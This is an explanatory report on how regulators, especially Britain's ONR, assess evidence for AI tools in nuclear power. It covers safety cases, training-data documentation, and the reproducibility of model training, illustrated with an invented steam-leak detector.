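# Obstacles to producing regulatory evidence for AI tools in nuclear power and other safety-critical sectors

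## What a regulator asks of an AI tool before it is licensed

Regulators in nuclear power, aviation, medicine and transport want evidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use before anyone relies on it. Engineers use the term "assurance" for the confidence that this evidence justifies. Methods for assuring software were developed for programs that people write line by line from a specification. Developers of most current artificial intelligence (AI) tools instead collect examples and use an algorithm to adjust a model until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes down how the tool should respond to every input. As a result, much of the evidence that regulators are used to seeing does not exist or takes another form.

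*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) argues that the bar is significantly higher in nuclear power than in other industries, because even an accident that kills nobody can displace populations and halt construction programmes around the world.

### The tools on offer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, surveyed uses of AI in nuclear power in September 2025. Its report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, describes dozens of uses, most still in pilot phases. They fall roughly into five kinds.

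Some of the AI tools being developed to inspect reactor vessel heads and welds between different metals have reached field trials. Ultrasonic examination of a weld produces a great deal of data, nearly all of it showing nothing wrong, and tired inspectors miss flaws. A neural network (a model built from layers of simple calculations) can mark the parts of the data that deserve a closer look.

Maintenance tools use temperature, flow and vibration readings to try to predict which component will fail. Some utilities have already switched part of their equipment from servicing at fixed intervals to servicing based on condition. Several plants also use AI to sort condition reports, in which staff record anything wrong, by severity.

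Document tools use large language models, which produce text in response to a prompt. Utilities use them to search and summarise decades of manuals and inspection reports, and Ontario Power Generation developed an assistant, ChatOPG, with Microsoft. Nobody has a good count of these tools. Verma and Williams point out that engineers and researchers use generative AI daily for data analysis and report writing, and that their organisations barely document this use.

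AI tools that advise operators are further from deployment. The IAEA describes a fault-diagnosis aid that researchers tested, with positive results, with crews on a full-scope simulator, which is a replica control room driven by a model of the plant. AI that adjusts or runs the plant itself is still mostly a research subject.

The AI tools that have progressed furthest are mostly those that produce output a person can check. A route map by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), judges that the industry is still early in the first phase of regulating and deploying AI.

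### Who has to prove what

The developer supplies evidence of where the data came from, how the tool performed in tests and what it cannot do. The licensee (usually called the "dutyholder" in British nuclear documents) is the organisation legally responsible for the facility. It uses that evidence to make an argument about its own plant, and the regulator judges that argument.

A draft revision of ONR's handbook for inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), places prime responsibility for safety on the licensee and does not allow it to be delegated. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have their own legal and professional responsibilities, but these do not reduce the licensee's. In *Safety cases*, another guide for inspectors, ONR also expects the licensee to have the technical capability to understand and act on work that suppliers have produced. A utility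 that buys a model without seeing the training data may struggle to meet that expectation, however good the model is.

Inspectors recheck only a sample, in proportion to the hazard. ONR's reasons for closer scrutiny include novelty and uncertainty, and an AI tool will usually involve both.

### The safety case

The safety case is the document that passes between licensee and regulator. It is a structured argument, made of claims and evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. One condition of a British nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Two others require the licensee to have arrangements for producing safety cases and for reviewing them periodically. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, announced in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that its current guide replaces two older ones and that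 it wants safety cases to be practical operating documents again.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, set out the usual anatomy. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. Take an invented example, in which a licensee wants a model to read the vibration of its cooling pumps and recommend when to service them:

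- Claim: using the model does not make a pump more likely to fail when the plant needs it.
- Evidence: the developer kept records of 200 past bearing failures out of training, and the model gave at least 30 days' warning in 194 of them.
- Argument: the records come from pumps of the same type and duty as the licensee's, so the model should do about as well in service. A yearly manual inspection will catch most of what it misses.

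An inspector would probably accept the figure of 194 but question the argument based on it. If the records come from another make of pump, or if staff quietly drop the yearly inspection because the model seems to work, the figure supports very little. The claim is also a comparison with the present servicing schedule, so the licensee needs to know how many failures that schedule misses, which nothing in the list covers.

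ONR expects a safety case to be complete, based on verifiable evidence, and balanced, which includes disclosing weaknesses in the case. How much it must contain depends on the stage. At early design it is mostly a statement of intent, whereas an operating plant needs developed arguments supported by evidence. A developer with a promising prototype can therefore start talking to a licensee well before all the evidence is available, but needs that evidence before the tool can go into service.

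### Goals and prescriptions

British law on nuclear safety mostly sets goals. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this as a duty to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In practice, a licensee has to keep adding protection until the money, time and trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

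A prescriptive rule, by contrast, fixes a feature, a limit or a test, and the licensee complies by meeting it. The statutory limits on radiation dose are prescriptive, so a single British licensee is subject to both kinds of rule.

ONR describes its framework as goal-setting and technology neutral, so AI faces the same principles as any other technology. This helps developers in one respect, since no rule excludes neural networks as such and a tool's benefits count in its favour. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through fitted gloves. It suggests that the risk of an AI system damaging the cabinet may be negligible compared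 with the radiation dose that workers no longer receive.

The drawback is that nobody can give the developer a checklist. The three regulators work through the example of an AI adviser in a control room, for which no specific standard exists. They would expect the licensee to find the nearest standards (for control rooms, software and classifying functions by importance), identify where these do not fit an AI system, and say how it will address each gap. They also hold to the old engineering preference for the simplest technology that does the job, so a licensee proposing a neural network should be ready to explain why a fixed alarm threshold would not be enough.

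Under a prescriptive regime, the difficulty depends on what the rule requires. A numerical test gives the developer a clear target, but a rule that every line of code must trace back to a written requirement may exclude a learned model altogether, whatever its benefits.

### How a model learns

Tracing is difficult because of how developers make these models. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often called weights. A simple regression has a handful of them, while a language model has billions. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as an ultrasonic scan labelled "crack" or "no crack". The training algorithm runs the scan through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. In unsupervised learning, there are no labels,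 and the algorithm looks for structure in the data, such as the normal vibration of a healthy pump. In reinforcement learning, the developer specifies a reward, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it.

Low error on the training examples proves little, because a model can learn their accidental quirks, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use training data to set the model's weights, and validation data, often drawn from the same pool, to check progress and choose between versions. They use test data, which should be completely independent, to measure the finished model. If they repeatedly adjust the model after seeing the test results, the test set gradually becomes more training data and the final score overstates the model's performance.

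"Validation" has different meanings in nuclear regulation and machine learning. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) uses the term for testing the complete system, hardware and software together, against its requirements. A machine-learning engineer who reports good validation results may mean only that the model was performing well partway through training. A licensee who submits those results as validation in the nuclear sense has supplied the wrong evidence, because they don't show that the complete system meets its requirements.

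*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard's study for ONR, largely leaves out models that keep learning in service. The licensee would have to show that every change such a model could make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The realistic candidate for a nuclear licence is a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

### The two-part justification

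Although ONR's regulation is goal-setting, it expects a two-part justification for safety systems that depend heavily on software. It normally applies this procedure when a licensee claims that the system will fail less often than about three times in every ten occasions on which it has to act. ONR expects this because testing the finished program is not enough on its own. A group of nuclear regulators states in a common position, published by ONR, that the quality of the specification, design and coding also matters.

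Production excellence covers how the supplier built the system. The licensee shows that the supplier followed accepted standards for safety software, ran a modern quality management system, and tested every function. People who did not work on the specification or design must validate the system, and further tests follow once it is on site.

Independent confidence-building measures evaluate the quality of the result. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the final product, checks the design process (including whether the design intent was realised), and assesses the test programme. If the team finds a significant number of faults, ONR also takes that as a sign of weakness in the other part, production excellence.

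Both rest on the assumption that someone can trace an intention through to the system's behaviour. Suppose the requirement is to shut the reactor down when coolant pressure passes a set value. A designer assigns that job to a module, a programmer writes the comparison, and a tester feeds in pressures just below and just above the limit. Each step produces something that another person can check against the previous step, and ONR defines verification as this kind of check.

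Adelard gives the example of a system required to find people in a camera image. The developer gathers labelled pictures, which in effect become the specification. Training turns them into weights, and no individual weight corresponds to "person" or to anything else in the requirement. The developer could not fix this by writing a fuller specification because, as Adelard remarks, anyone who could state the correct output for every possible input could probably program the function without AI.

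Production excellence is harder to demonstrate for an AI tool for two reasons. First, good practice for AI development is unsettled, and any written standard may soon be out of date. Second, even if a supplier followed an agreed standard exactly, the benefit would be smaller than usual. Each stage of conventional development serves partly to catch mistakes made in earlier stages, but AI development offers little to compare between stages.

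The independent team can still analyse the code that runs the model and show, for example, that it will not crash, but this analysis does not cover what the model has learned. To check that, the team mostly has to feed the model inputs and examine its outputs. For the pressure limit, the team can infer from a few well-chosen tests what happens at all the pressures in between, but a neural network may handle two similar images correctly and get a third, lying between them, badly wrong.

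Adelard bases these conclusions on engineering reasoning rather than experiment, but others share its concerns. In 2024 CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance of their safety. Lee and colleagues go further and find that AI undermines nearly all the premises of the classical safety case. However, they mainly discuss generative AI, whose abilities developers discover after training and whose suppliers may change the model without notice. A small image classifier with fixed weights, running on the licensee's own computer, violates fewer of those premises, so their finding does not apply equally to every tool in a plant.

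Where production has weaknesses, ONR's procedure allows the licensee to apply compensating measures and justify them in the safety case. The safety case for an AI tool will depend on these measures more than usual. The easiest ones to defend are often outside the model, where another system or a person stops a wrong output from doing harm. The details may change soon. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) has a section on programmable safety systems, and *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final principles.

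### Grading a tool by what its failure could do

If the case depends on what happens when the model is wrong, it helps to sort tools on that basis. CNSC, ONR and NRC sort them by how serious the consequences of a failure could be and how much the AI decides for itself.

| | A person decides, with help from the AI | The AI decides, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |
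| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |

Autonomy matters mainly because it affects whether people have time to check the tool's output. On the left of the table, someone can check the output before acting on it, but on the right there may be no time to do so, even where a check is technically possible.

An algorithm that controls the reactor or triggers its protection belongs in region four. The regulators think such an algorithm can be justified either by showing that the AI works properly or by having a more robust system contain its failures. Showing that the AI works properly is very hard at present, given the state of the two-part justification.

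The weld-inspection tool probably belongs in region three, although the regulators do not place it themselves. They put tools that help design or maintain safety systems there, and they worry about errors that nobody notices. An inspector reviews every stretch of weld that the network flags, but if the tool is to save any time, nobody looks as closely at the unflagged stretches, where a missed crack would be. The human check therefore catches false alarms much better than misses. A fault in one model can also affect every reactor that uses it.

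The regulators' own example is a maintenance tool that could increase demands on the reactor's protection system, even though it looks like the most harmless of the three. A licensee uses AI to study maintenance records from the turbine, which turns steam into rotation for the generator, and to see which jobs it could do less often. The tool only advises and the turbine is not a safety system, which suggests region one. With less maintenance, however, the turbine may trip, or shut itself down, without good cause more often. Turbine trips lead to reactor trips, each of which is a demand on the protection system.

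Suppose, for illustration, that the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the reactor trips once a year. A trip without protection would then happen about once in 10,000 years. If the maintenance cuts double the number of trips, it would happen about once in 5,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged. Under a draft ONR principle, faults and spurious trips in supporting systems should not place excessive demands on safety systems.

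So the grade depends on how far someone traces the consequences. One licensee might trace them only as far as the turbine and accept light evidence, while another, with the same tool, traces them to the protection system and asks the developer for much more. The regulators offer the grid as one way to think about risk and do not quantify that risk, so the grid will not resolve the disagreement.

That situation lacks assurance consistency, which means evidence that meets the same standard across tools, versions, sites and regulators. Consistency is harder to achieve across borders. CNSC, ONR and NRC intend to harmonise their approaches where they can, but acceptance by one does not bind the others, and each may want to make its own assessment.

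## Documenting and justifying the training data

Adelard regards a learned model's training data as its specification. On this view, an inspector who wants to check what the developer asked for has to look at the data, and the developer has to explain why it chose them.

One hypothetical example is a tool that detects steam leaks by sound. Microphones beside the pipework in a turbine hall make one-minute recordings, and a model classifies each as "leak" or "no leak". When the model flags a leak, an operator sends someone to look.

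### From requirement to recordings

The written requirement might be only that the model must detect steam leaks from valves and flanges, the bolted joints between pipes. This doesn't specify how much steam has to escape before it counts as a leak, or whether a valve is leaking if it hisses for a few seconds while closing. In a conventional project, an engineer would settle these questions in a more detailed requirement and a programmer would turn the answers into code. When a model is trained on labelled recordings, the people who label them settle these questions, possibly without realising it. If they treat faint hisses as background noise, the model learns to ignore them, and no document records the decision. Adelard considers such mismatches between the requirement and the labels likely, and a significant obstacle to showing that the model meets its requirements.

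An inspector can trace the tool's requirement to a requirement for the data, such as "include leaks from every type of valve in the hall", and then to the recordings themselves. The developer can show that these recordings exist, but the inspector can't trace the requirement through the model's weights. Adelard thinks it would be challenging, if not impossible, to demonstrate that the requirements for the data and the algorithm together satisfy the requirement for the tool.

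Correcting a mistake is awkward for the same reason. If the model misses leaks from one type of valve, the developer adds recordings of that valve and retrains the model, which can change its output on every other recording. In conventional software, a programmer can correct a wrong limit by changing one line and can usually work out what else depends on it.

Any model will be wrong on some inputs, so none can meet a requirement to "detect all leaks". Adelard recommends that the requirement instead state the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance, which may differ between kinds of error. The leak detector might have to find 95% of leaks above a stated steam flow and raise false alarms on no more than 2% of the other recordings. The developer can then check whether the data are adequate. If they contain no leaks near the stated flow, for example, they cannot support a claim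 that the detector meets the requirement.

### Relevance

Adelard proposes that the safety case should justify a data set against three principles: relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. The approach has a precedent, since licensees must already justify operating records when they argue that a component is dependable because it has worked well elsewhere. Adelard calls for more research into applying the principles to AI data, so developers cannot yet look up what justification would be accepted.

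To show that data are relevant to the intended use, the developer needs a record of which plant, equipment and sensors produced them, when, and in what operating state. The record should also cover how the developer selected the data, including what was available but left out.

A medical example suggests that details about sensors are worth documenting. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, examined the package inserts of 20 AI products approved in Japan. One product marks possible lung nodules on CT scans, and its insert gives separate results for four makes of scanner. The product found between 65% and 69% of nodules on every make, but it placed 1.3 false marks per patient on scans from Canon machines and 2.9 on scans from Siemens machines. The developer could not have noticed this difference without recording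 the make of scanner. The whole test had only 232 cases, so part of the difference may be due to chance or to differences between the patients.

Nobody can judge whether training data are relevant without knowing the tool's intended use, and descriptions of that use are often vague. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the intended-use statements of 948 AI medical devices listed by the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and found that 565 did not mention the patient's age. A hospital that wants to use one of those 565 devices on children cannot tell from the statement whether data from adults would be relevant. An inspector would have the same difficulty with a nuclear tool described only as "for monitoring pumps".

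### Integrity

Wrong labels or missing features in the training data weaken every claim that depends on the data, so the developer has to show that the data are trustworthy. Security also matters, because anyone who can tamper with the data can change how the tool behaves.

The IAEA recommends logging each step of data preparation with a version number, so that someone can later trace the data from source to use. It also recommends making named people responsible for each source. Cleaning deserves particular attention because it involves judgement. A burst of noise in a recording may come from a faulty microphone or from the first seconds of a leak, so a developer who deletes every burst may lose some of the most useful examples. The record should therefore give the rule for removing data and the number of items removed, and the developer should keep the originals. The IAEA suggests that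 a plant may need to store some raw sensor data indefinitely to explain failures discovered later.

The labelling should have its own record. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance on medical AI, recommends a standard labelling procedure, more than one expert if possible, and an agreed way of reaching consensus. Each expert's original label is worth keeping as well as the final one, because disagreement may mean that the requirement is ambiguous or that the recording doesn't contain enough information to decide. In either case, the model's score on those recordings means little because nobody knows the right answer.

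### Sufficiency and completeness

A developer also needs enough data, and the data must cover the conditions in which the tool has to work. Adelard includes accidents and the failure of other components, such as sensors, among these conditions, and wants the data to reflect noise and gradual drift in sensor readings.

There is no standard number of examples for training a model. More data generally improve a model, but with diminishing returns, and tasks with complicated inputs need more data than tasks with simple inputs. Public collections for computer vision often hold millions of labelled images, far more than most nuclear projects could gather. *Navigating uncharted waters*, a paper on radiology and the European Union's AI Act, raises the question of how to show quantitatively that a data set is representative and complete. It finds no clear guidance even in a recently updated reporting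 checklist for AI in medical imaging.

Counting recordings is only part of justifying the training data. For the leak detector, the developer would list the conditions that affect the sound (valve type, leak size, reactor power, nearby machinery and microphone position) and count the recordings of each combination. If each condition has four possible values, there are 1,024 combinations, and most will have no recordings. For each empty combination, the developer then has to argue that it cannot occur or does not matter, or else list it as a known gap.

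Adelard accepts that no data set will be perfect, so a licensee can list the gaps in its data without admitting failure. However, the IAEA advises against assuming anything about performance outside the range that the test data cover. Each documented gap should therefore limit where and when the licensee uses the tool.

### Plant data, open data and simulations

Developers usually have the most trouble obtaining the data that are easiest to justify. The IAEA rates how suitable four sources of data are for training and for final testing. Its "field data" come from sensors or staff at a working plant, and its "artificial data" include simulations.

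| Source | Training | Final testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field data | Suitable | Preferred | Faults and accidents are rare |
| Laboratory data | Suitable | Needs a justification | Conditions are cleaner than in a plant |
| Artificial data | Suitable | Needs a stronger justification | The model may respond to quirks of the method that generated them |
| Open or other unvetted data | Needs a justification | Needs a justification | Origin and accuracy are often unknown |

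According to the IAEA, field data should make up most of the final test set, and the developer should also calculate the score on the field data alone. For some uses, no single plant has enough field data. Operators hold the data but often lack the skills to build a model. They also hesitate to share commercially or legally sensitive material with the companies and universities that have those skills but often lack data. The IAEA suggests formal sharing agreements, anonymised data, records from decommissioned plants, and field trials in which developers work with the data on site. The record must cover each of these arrangements. If an operator anonymises its data, for instance, someone has to check that the altered data still suit their purpose.

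Open and commercial data sets are larger and more varied, but their mix of examples is unlikely to match the plant's. Adelard suggests choosing a suitable subset, which is easier when the supplier can name the original sources. Often nobody can name them, and a data set's popularity does not indicate its quality. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a systematic review that found major documentation shortfalls in more than 75% of the COVID-19 data sets that AI developers reused most often.

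Open data also make it hard to keep test data independent of the training data. A developer who adapts a pre-trained model often has no record of the supplier's training data, which may include an open test set. Publishing a carefully checked test set does not solve this for long, because other developers can then train on it.

Developers can produce simulated recordings in almost any quantity by calculating them from a physical model of the leak, generating them with another AI model, or altering real recordings. But even the most detailed simulation simplifies something, and developers have a limited understanding of how small changes in the data affect the trained model. Adelard therefore thinks it will be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, though simulations can make up for weaknesses in other data sets.

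If the training data are the specification, so are the assumptions in the simulator that produced them. For example, a model trained only on the simulated sound of steam escaping through clean round holes may miss a leak through a ragged crack. An inspector would need to see those assumptions and the model's results on real leaks that the developer kept out of training.

### Too few faults

A plant relies most on a safety tool when something has gone wrong, but a well-run plant produces few examples of such events. Weld inspection also has few real defects to draw on. If one recording in 10,000 contains a leak, a model that always outputs "no leak" would be right 99.99% of the time but useless, because it would miss every leak.

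One remedy is to deliberately run components to failure in a laboratory to collect data on different faults. The IAEA describes laboratories that do this, although their data may lack some features of the working plant. Another remedy is to include more faults in the training data than the plant would produce. Adelard gives the example of a leak monitor whose training data over-represent different types of leak so that the model learns to recognise them all.

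This changes the distribution of the data, so some of the usual performance measures no longer describe how the model would perform in the plant. Suppose the leak detector's test set has 1,000 recordings with leaks and 4,000 without. The model finds 950 of the leaks and raises a false alarm on 80 (2%) of the recordings without leaks. In the test, 950 of its 1,030 alarms are genuine, or about 92%.

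In the turbine hall, one recording in 10,000 contains a leak. At the same 2% false-alarm rate, the model raises about 200 false alarms for every leak recording, so only about one alarm in 200 is genuine. A single microphone making one recording a minute produces 10,080 recordings a week.

The same problem affects any confidence figure the model reports. The odds of a leak were one to four in the training data but are one to 9,999 in the hall, about 2,500 times lower. If a well-calibrated model reports a 90% chance of a leak, the odds are nine to one. Dividing those odds by 2,500 gives a chance of about 0.4% in the hall.

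A developer can easily make this correction if someone recorded both proportions. The correction is valid only if the leaks and background noise in the data resemble those in the hall, because otherwise the rates of 95% and 2% will not carry over either. The developer could therefore use one test set rich in real leaks to estimate how many the tool misses, and another made up of a long run of ordinary recordings to estimate false alarms.

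### Leakage and shortcuts

A model can also score well in testing for reasons that will not help it in service. One such reason is data leakage, where information from the training data reaches the test data. The IAEA warns that this biases the assessment in the model's favour.

Training and test sets can overlap in substance even when no recording appears in both. A two-hour steam leak produces 120 one-minute recordings that sound much alike. If the developer divides them at random, most go into the training set and some into the test set. The model can then score well by recognising that particular leak, but the licensee needs to know whether it will recognise the next one. The developer can avoid this by keeping all recordings of a leak in the same set. Altered copies of a recording should also stay with the original.

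A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has no real connection to it. Adelard describes a hypothetical model trained to find abnormalities in X-ray images. Most of the positive examples come from one hospital, whose name appears in the images, and the model learns to detect the name instead of the abnormalities.

No split of that data set would reveal the problem, because the name helps the model as much in testing as in training. Adelard notes that a test set taken from the same collection cannot identify faults present throughout that collection. The high score is evidence that the model can tell one hospital's images from another's. The developer could check whether it can do more by masking the name, or by testing the model on images from a hospital that supplied none of the data. But someone has to suspect the shortcut first, which is much easier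 if the record shows where the positive examples came from.

### What medical device makers publish

Medicine offers the best chance to see how often developers disclose such information, because the FDA publishes summaries of the AI devices it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 of them. The sample size was missing from 53% of the summaries, and the number of sites from 82%. Only 31 devices (4.5%) had figures on the make-up of the study population. Where a sample size was available, the median was 300 people, with a range of 5 to 374,160.

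Summaries for newer devices report demographic data somewhat more often. Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 77 had summaries with data on sex, race or ethnicity, according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Only 26 summaries, or 15.5% of the devices, covered race or ethnicity, compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorised up to 2023.

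A broader audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), used a keyword search and a manual check to look for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI in 1,105 summaries published between 2021 and 2025. It found none in 586 summaries, and none of the other 519 covered all six principles. A keyword search can miss evidence that a company describes in unusual terms, so the true figures may be a little better.

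These audits provide less information about training data than they seem to, because many of their figures describe the people on whom a company tested its device. The most direct figure comes from an analysis of 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, reported by the trade publisher OPEN MINDS in *Half of 24 FDA cleared clinical AI or machine learning devices*. For 12 of the devices, researchers found no information on the training or validation data in either the FDA summaries or journal articles.

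The gap also exists outside the United States. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* surveyed medium- to high-risk radiology tools on the European market and found that most had no public information on how the developer collected the training data or on the population they came from. In Japan, Kikuchi and colleagues found only the total number of cases, with no breakdown, for 16 of the 20 products they examined, and for one of those products the total was 30.

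These audits cover only what companies publish, and regulators may have seen more. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, caution that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean weak oversight, since some FDA monitoring is not public. Developers may therefore hold records that the audits could not see. Even so, the audits show that a buyer often cannot rely on public documents, which matters to a nuclear licensee who has to understand a supplier's work. Such a licensee would do well to require the data record in the contract.

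Suppliers may not give useful answers when asked about their training data. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) applies a three-point scale to what companies tell public bodies about the training data behind their AI products. In one answer with the lowest score, a company selling object detection for cities mentions "in-house and commercial datasets" and says its methods were legal and better than standard practice. An inspector could not apply any of Adelard's principles to this answer. In an answer with the highest score, the supplier of a writing tool says it uses a random sample of text from free personal accounts, after removing identifying details. This is much better, but it still omits the amount and kinds of text.

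Even a detailed answer is only a statement by the supplier. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes disclosing facts about data from verifying them, and suggests that regulators could inspect the code that processed the data. Nuclear inspectors sample the evidence, so a short data record is useful to them mainly as an index to files and code they can then open.

The audits count what is missing but do not cover developers' reasons. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* offers some indication of these from a questionnaire about three medical AI tools. Each answer received no, half or full credit. Two tools reached 67% of the possible score and the third 59%. The main obstacles were business constraints and a lack of information about data from outside sources. The paper describes this evidence as anecdotal, and three medical tools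 cannot represent safety-critical projects in general.

Still, the distinction is useful because a company may be willing to show a licensee its records under a confidentiality agreement, but no agreement can recover information that the data set's creators never wrote down.

### A data record for the leak detector

A one-page record for the invented leak detector might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
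|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag steam leaks from valves and flanges in the turbine hall of one reactor unit. An operator checks every alarm. |
| Origin: plant | 12 microphones, March to November 2025: 42,000 recordings without leaks and 600 recordings of six real leaks, 100 of each. |
| Origin: test rig | 3,400 recordings of valves that engineers made to leak. |
| Origin: simulation | 6,000 recordings that combine leak sounds from the rig with background noise from the plant. |
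| Selection | Full power only. Start-up and shutdown are too noisy. |
| Cleaning | The developer removed 2,000 plant recordings without leaks because of microphone faults, and kept the originals. |
| Labels | Maintenance reports identify the real leaks. As a check, two engineers labelled 1,000 plant recordings and disagreed on 30. A third engineer decided. |
| Split | Random: 40,000 recordings for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. |
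| Known gaps | No leaks below 5 kilograms of steam an hour. No winter recordings. |
| Test result | The model found 950 of 1,000 leak recordings and raised false alarms on 80 of 4,000 others. |

This is more than most of the medical summaries contain, and an inspector could use it. The inspector would probably first question the random split, which put about 80 of the 100 recordings of each real leak into training and about ten into the test, so the model was trained on recordings of every real leak in the test. The inspector would ask the developer to train the model on five leaks, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each leak has been the test case. Even if the model found all six, the evidence would be weak, because at 95% confidence a perfect score on six independent leaks is compatible with a tool that misses almost four leaks in ten.

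The record does not show how well the model detects real leaks. The model missed 50 of the 1,000 leak recordings in the test. Only about 60 of the 1,000 came from the plant, but nearly all of the missed recordings could be among them. Separate scores for plant, rig and simulated recordings would show whether they were.

The model may also have learned to recognize the rig rather than the leaks. Every recording from the rig contains a leak, and the simulations reuse the rig's sounds, so 9,400 of the 10,000 leak recordings also contain any background noise from its equipment. If the recorder has a faint hum, for example, the model may have learned to detect the hum. The developer could check by recording the rig with the valves shut and seeing whether the model still reports a leak.

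The entries on selection and cleaning show that the data contain no start-ups, shutdowns or faulty microphones, all of which will occur in the turbine hall. Either the licensee must be able to recognise these conditions and switch the tool off, or the developer needs more data.

The inspector might also doubt that an operator checks every alarm. With 12 microphones and a 2% false-alarm rate, the tool would raise about 2,400 false alarms a week. If operators start to ignore alarms, the safety case loses the human check it relies on.

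The two engineers agreed on 97% of the recordings, but they could still have disagreed about most of the possible leaks, because most recordings obviously contain no leak. If each engineer marked 20 recordings as leaks and only five were the same, they would disagree on 30, the number in the record, and agree on only five of the 35 that at least one of them called a leak. The inspector would want to see the individual labels and hear some of the recordings.

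Finally, the developer needs evidence that the 40,000 "no leak" recordings contain no leaks. The label means only that nobody filed a maintenance report. Recordings of small leaks that staff never noticed would have the same label, and the developer would have trained the model to ignore such leaks.

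## Reproducing training runs and outputs

If the developer of the leak detector trained it again on the same 40,000 recordings, the second model would probably have different weights and miss some leaks that the first one found. This may alarm an inspector used to conventional software, because building a program twice from the same source code normally gives two programs that behave alike. How much the difference matters depends on what the inspector needs to see repeated.

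### Three meanings of "reproducible"

An inspector who asks for a reproducible result may want any of the following:

- Repeatable training: someone runs the training again with the same data and code and gets the same model.
- Repeatable output: someone gives the finished model the same input again and gets the same output.
- Repeatable test result: an independent team tests the tool and reaches the same conclusion about how well it performs.

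Incident investigations depend on repeatable output. If the tool misses a leak, investigators will want to play it the same recording and reproduce the failure. The licensee also relies on repeatable output when it uses tests of one copy of the model as evidence about the copy in the turbine hall.

Repeatable training is mainly a check on provenance. If an auditor can rebuild exactly the same weights from the declared data and code, the developer can't have used undeclared data. Repeatable training also helps when the developer corrects a fault and retrains the model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in behavior came from the correction or from chance. But a licensee that has the finished weights on file can use the tool without repeating the training.

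The performance claim in the safety case depends on the test result. A bad model can be perfectly repeatable, so repeatable training and output can't replace a test by people who had no part in building the tool.

### Why two training runs differ

Training usually starts from random weights. The program then processes the examples in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights after each batch, so a different order produces different adjustments. To discourage overfitting, many developers also alter examples at random, such as by shifting an image a few pixels, or switch off random parts of the model during training.

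All these random choices come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. Fixing the seed removes this variation, at least on one machine. Different hardware can produce different numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared five types of GPU, the graphics chips on which most developers train models. The random numbers matched only in sets of up to 40,960. In a set of 40,961, an older type of GPU produced different numbers from the rest.

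Rounding is harder to control. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of addition can change a sum. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- Starting with the small numbers, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

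Real computers keep more digits, so each error is much smaller, but training involves an enormous number of additions. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units. Some operations then add the partial sums in whatever order the units finish, which can change from one run to the next on the same machine. A different GPU or a new version of a software library may split the sum differently. Some processors also calculate a × b + c with a single rounding at the end, while others round after the multiplication as well.

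A difference in the tenth digit can grow much larger during training, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a small image classifier with every source of variation switched off, then trained it again after changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the data, one version classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. Training ended with two different models, both close to 90% accuracy.

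Summers and Dinneen also varied one source of variation at a time, with 100 runs for each. The standard deviation of the accuracy (a measure of spread, with about two-thirds of runs normally within one standard deviation of the average) was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points, and any two models gave different answers for about 11% of the test images. These figures were nearly the same whether the runs differed in their starting weights, the order of the data, or only the rounding inside one GPU library. A developer who fixes every seed but ignores the library will therefore see almost the full variation. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) similarly found that with fixed seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was still 74% of what it was with different seeds.

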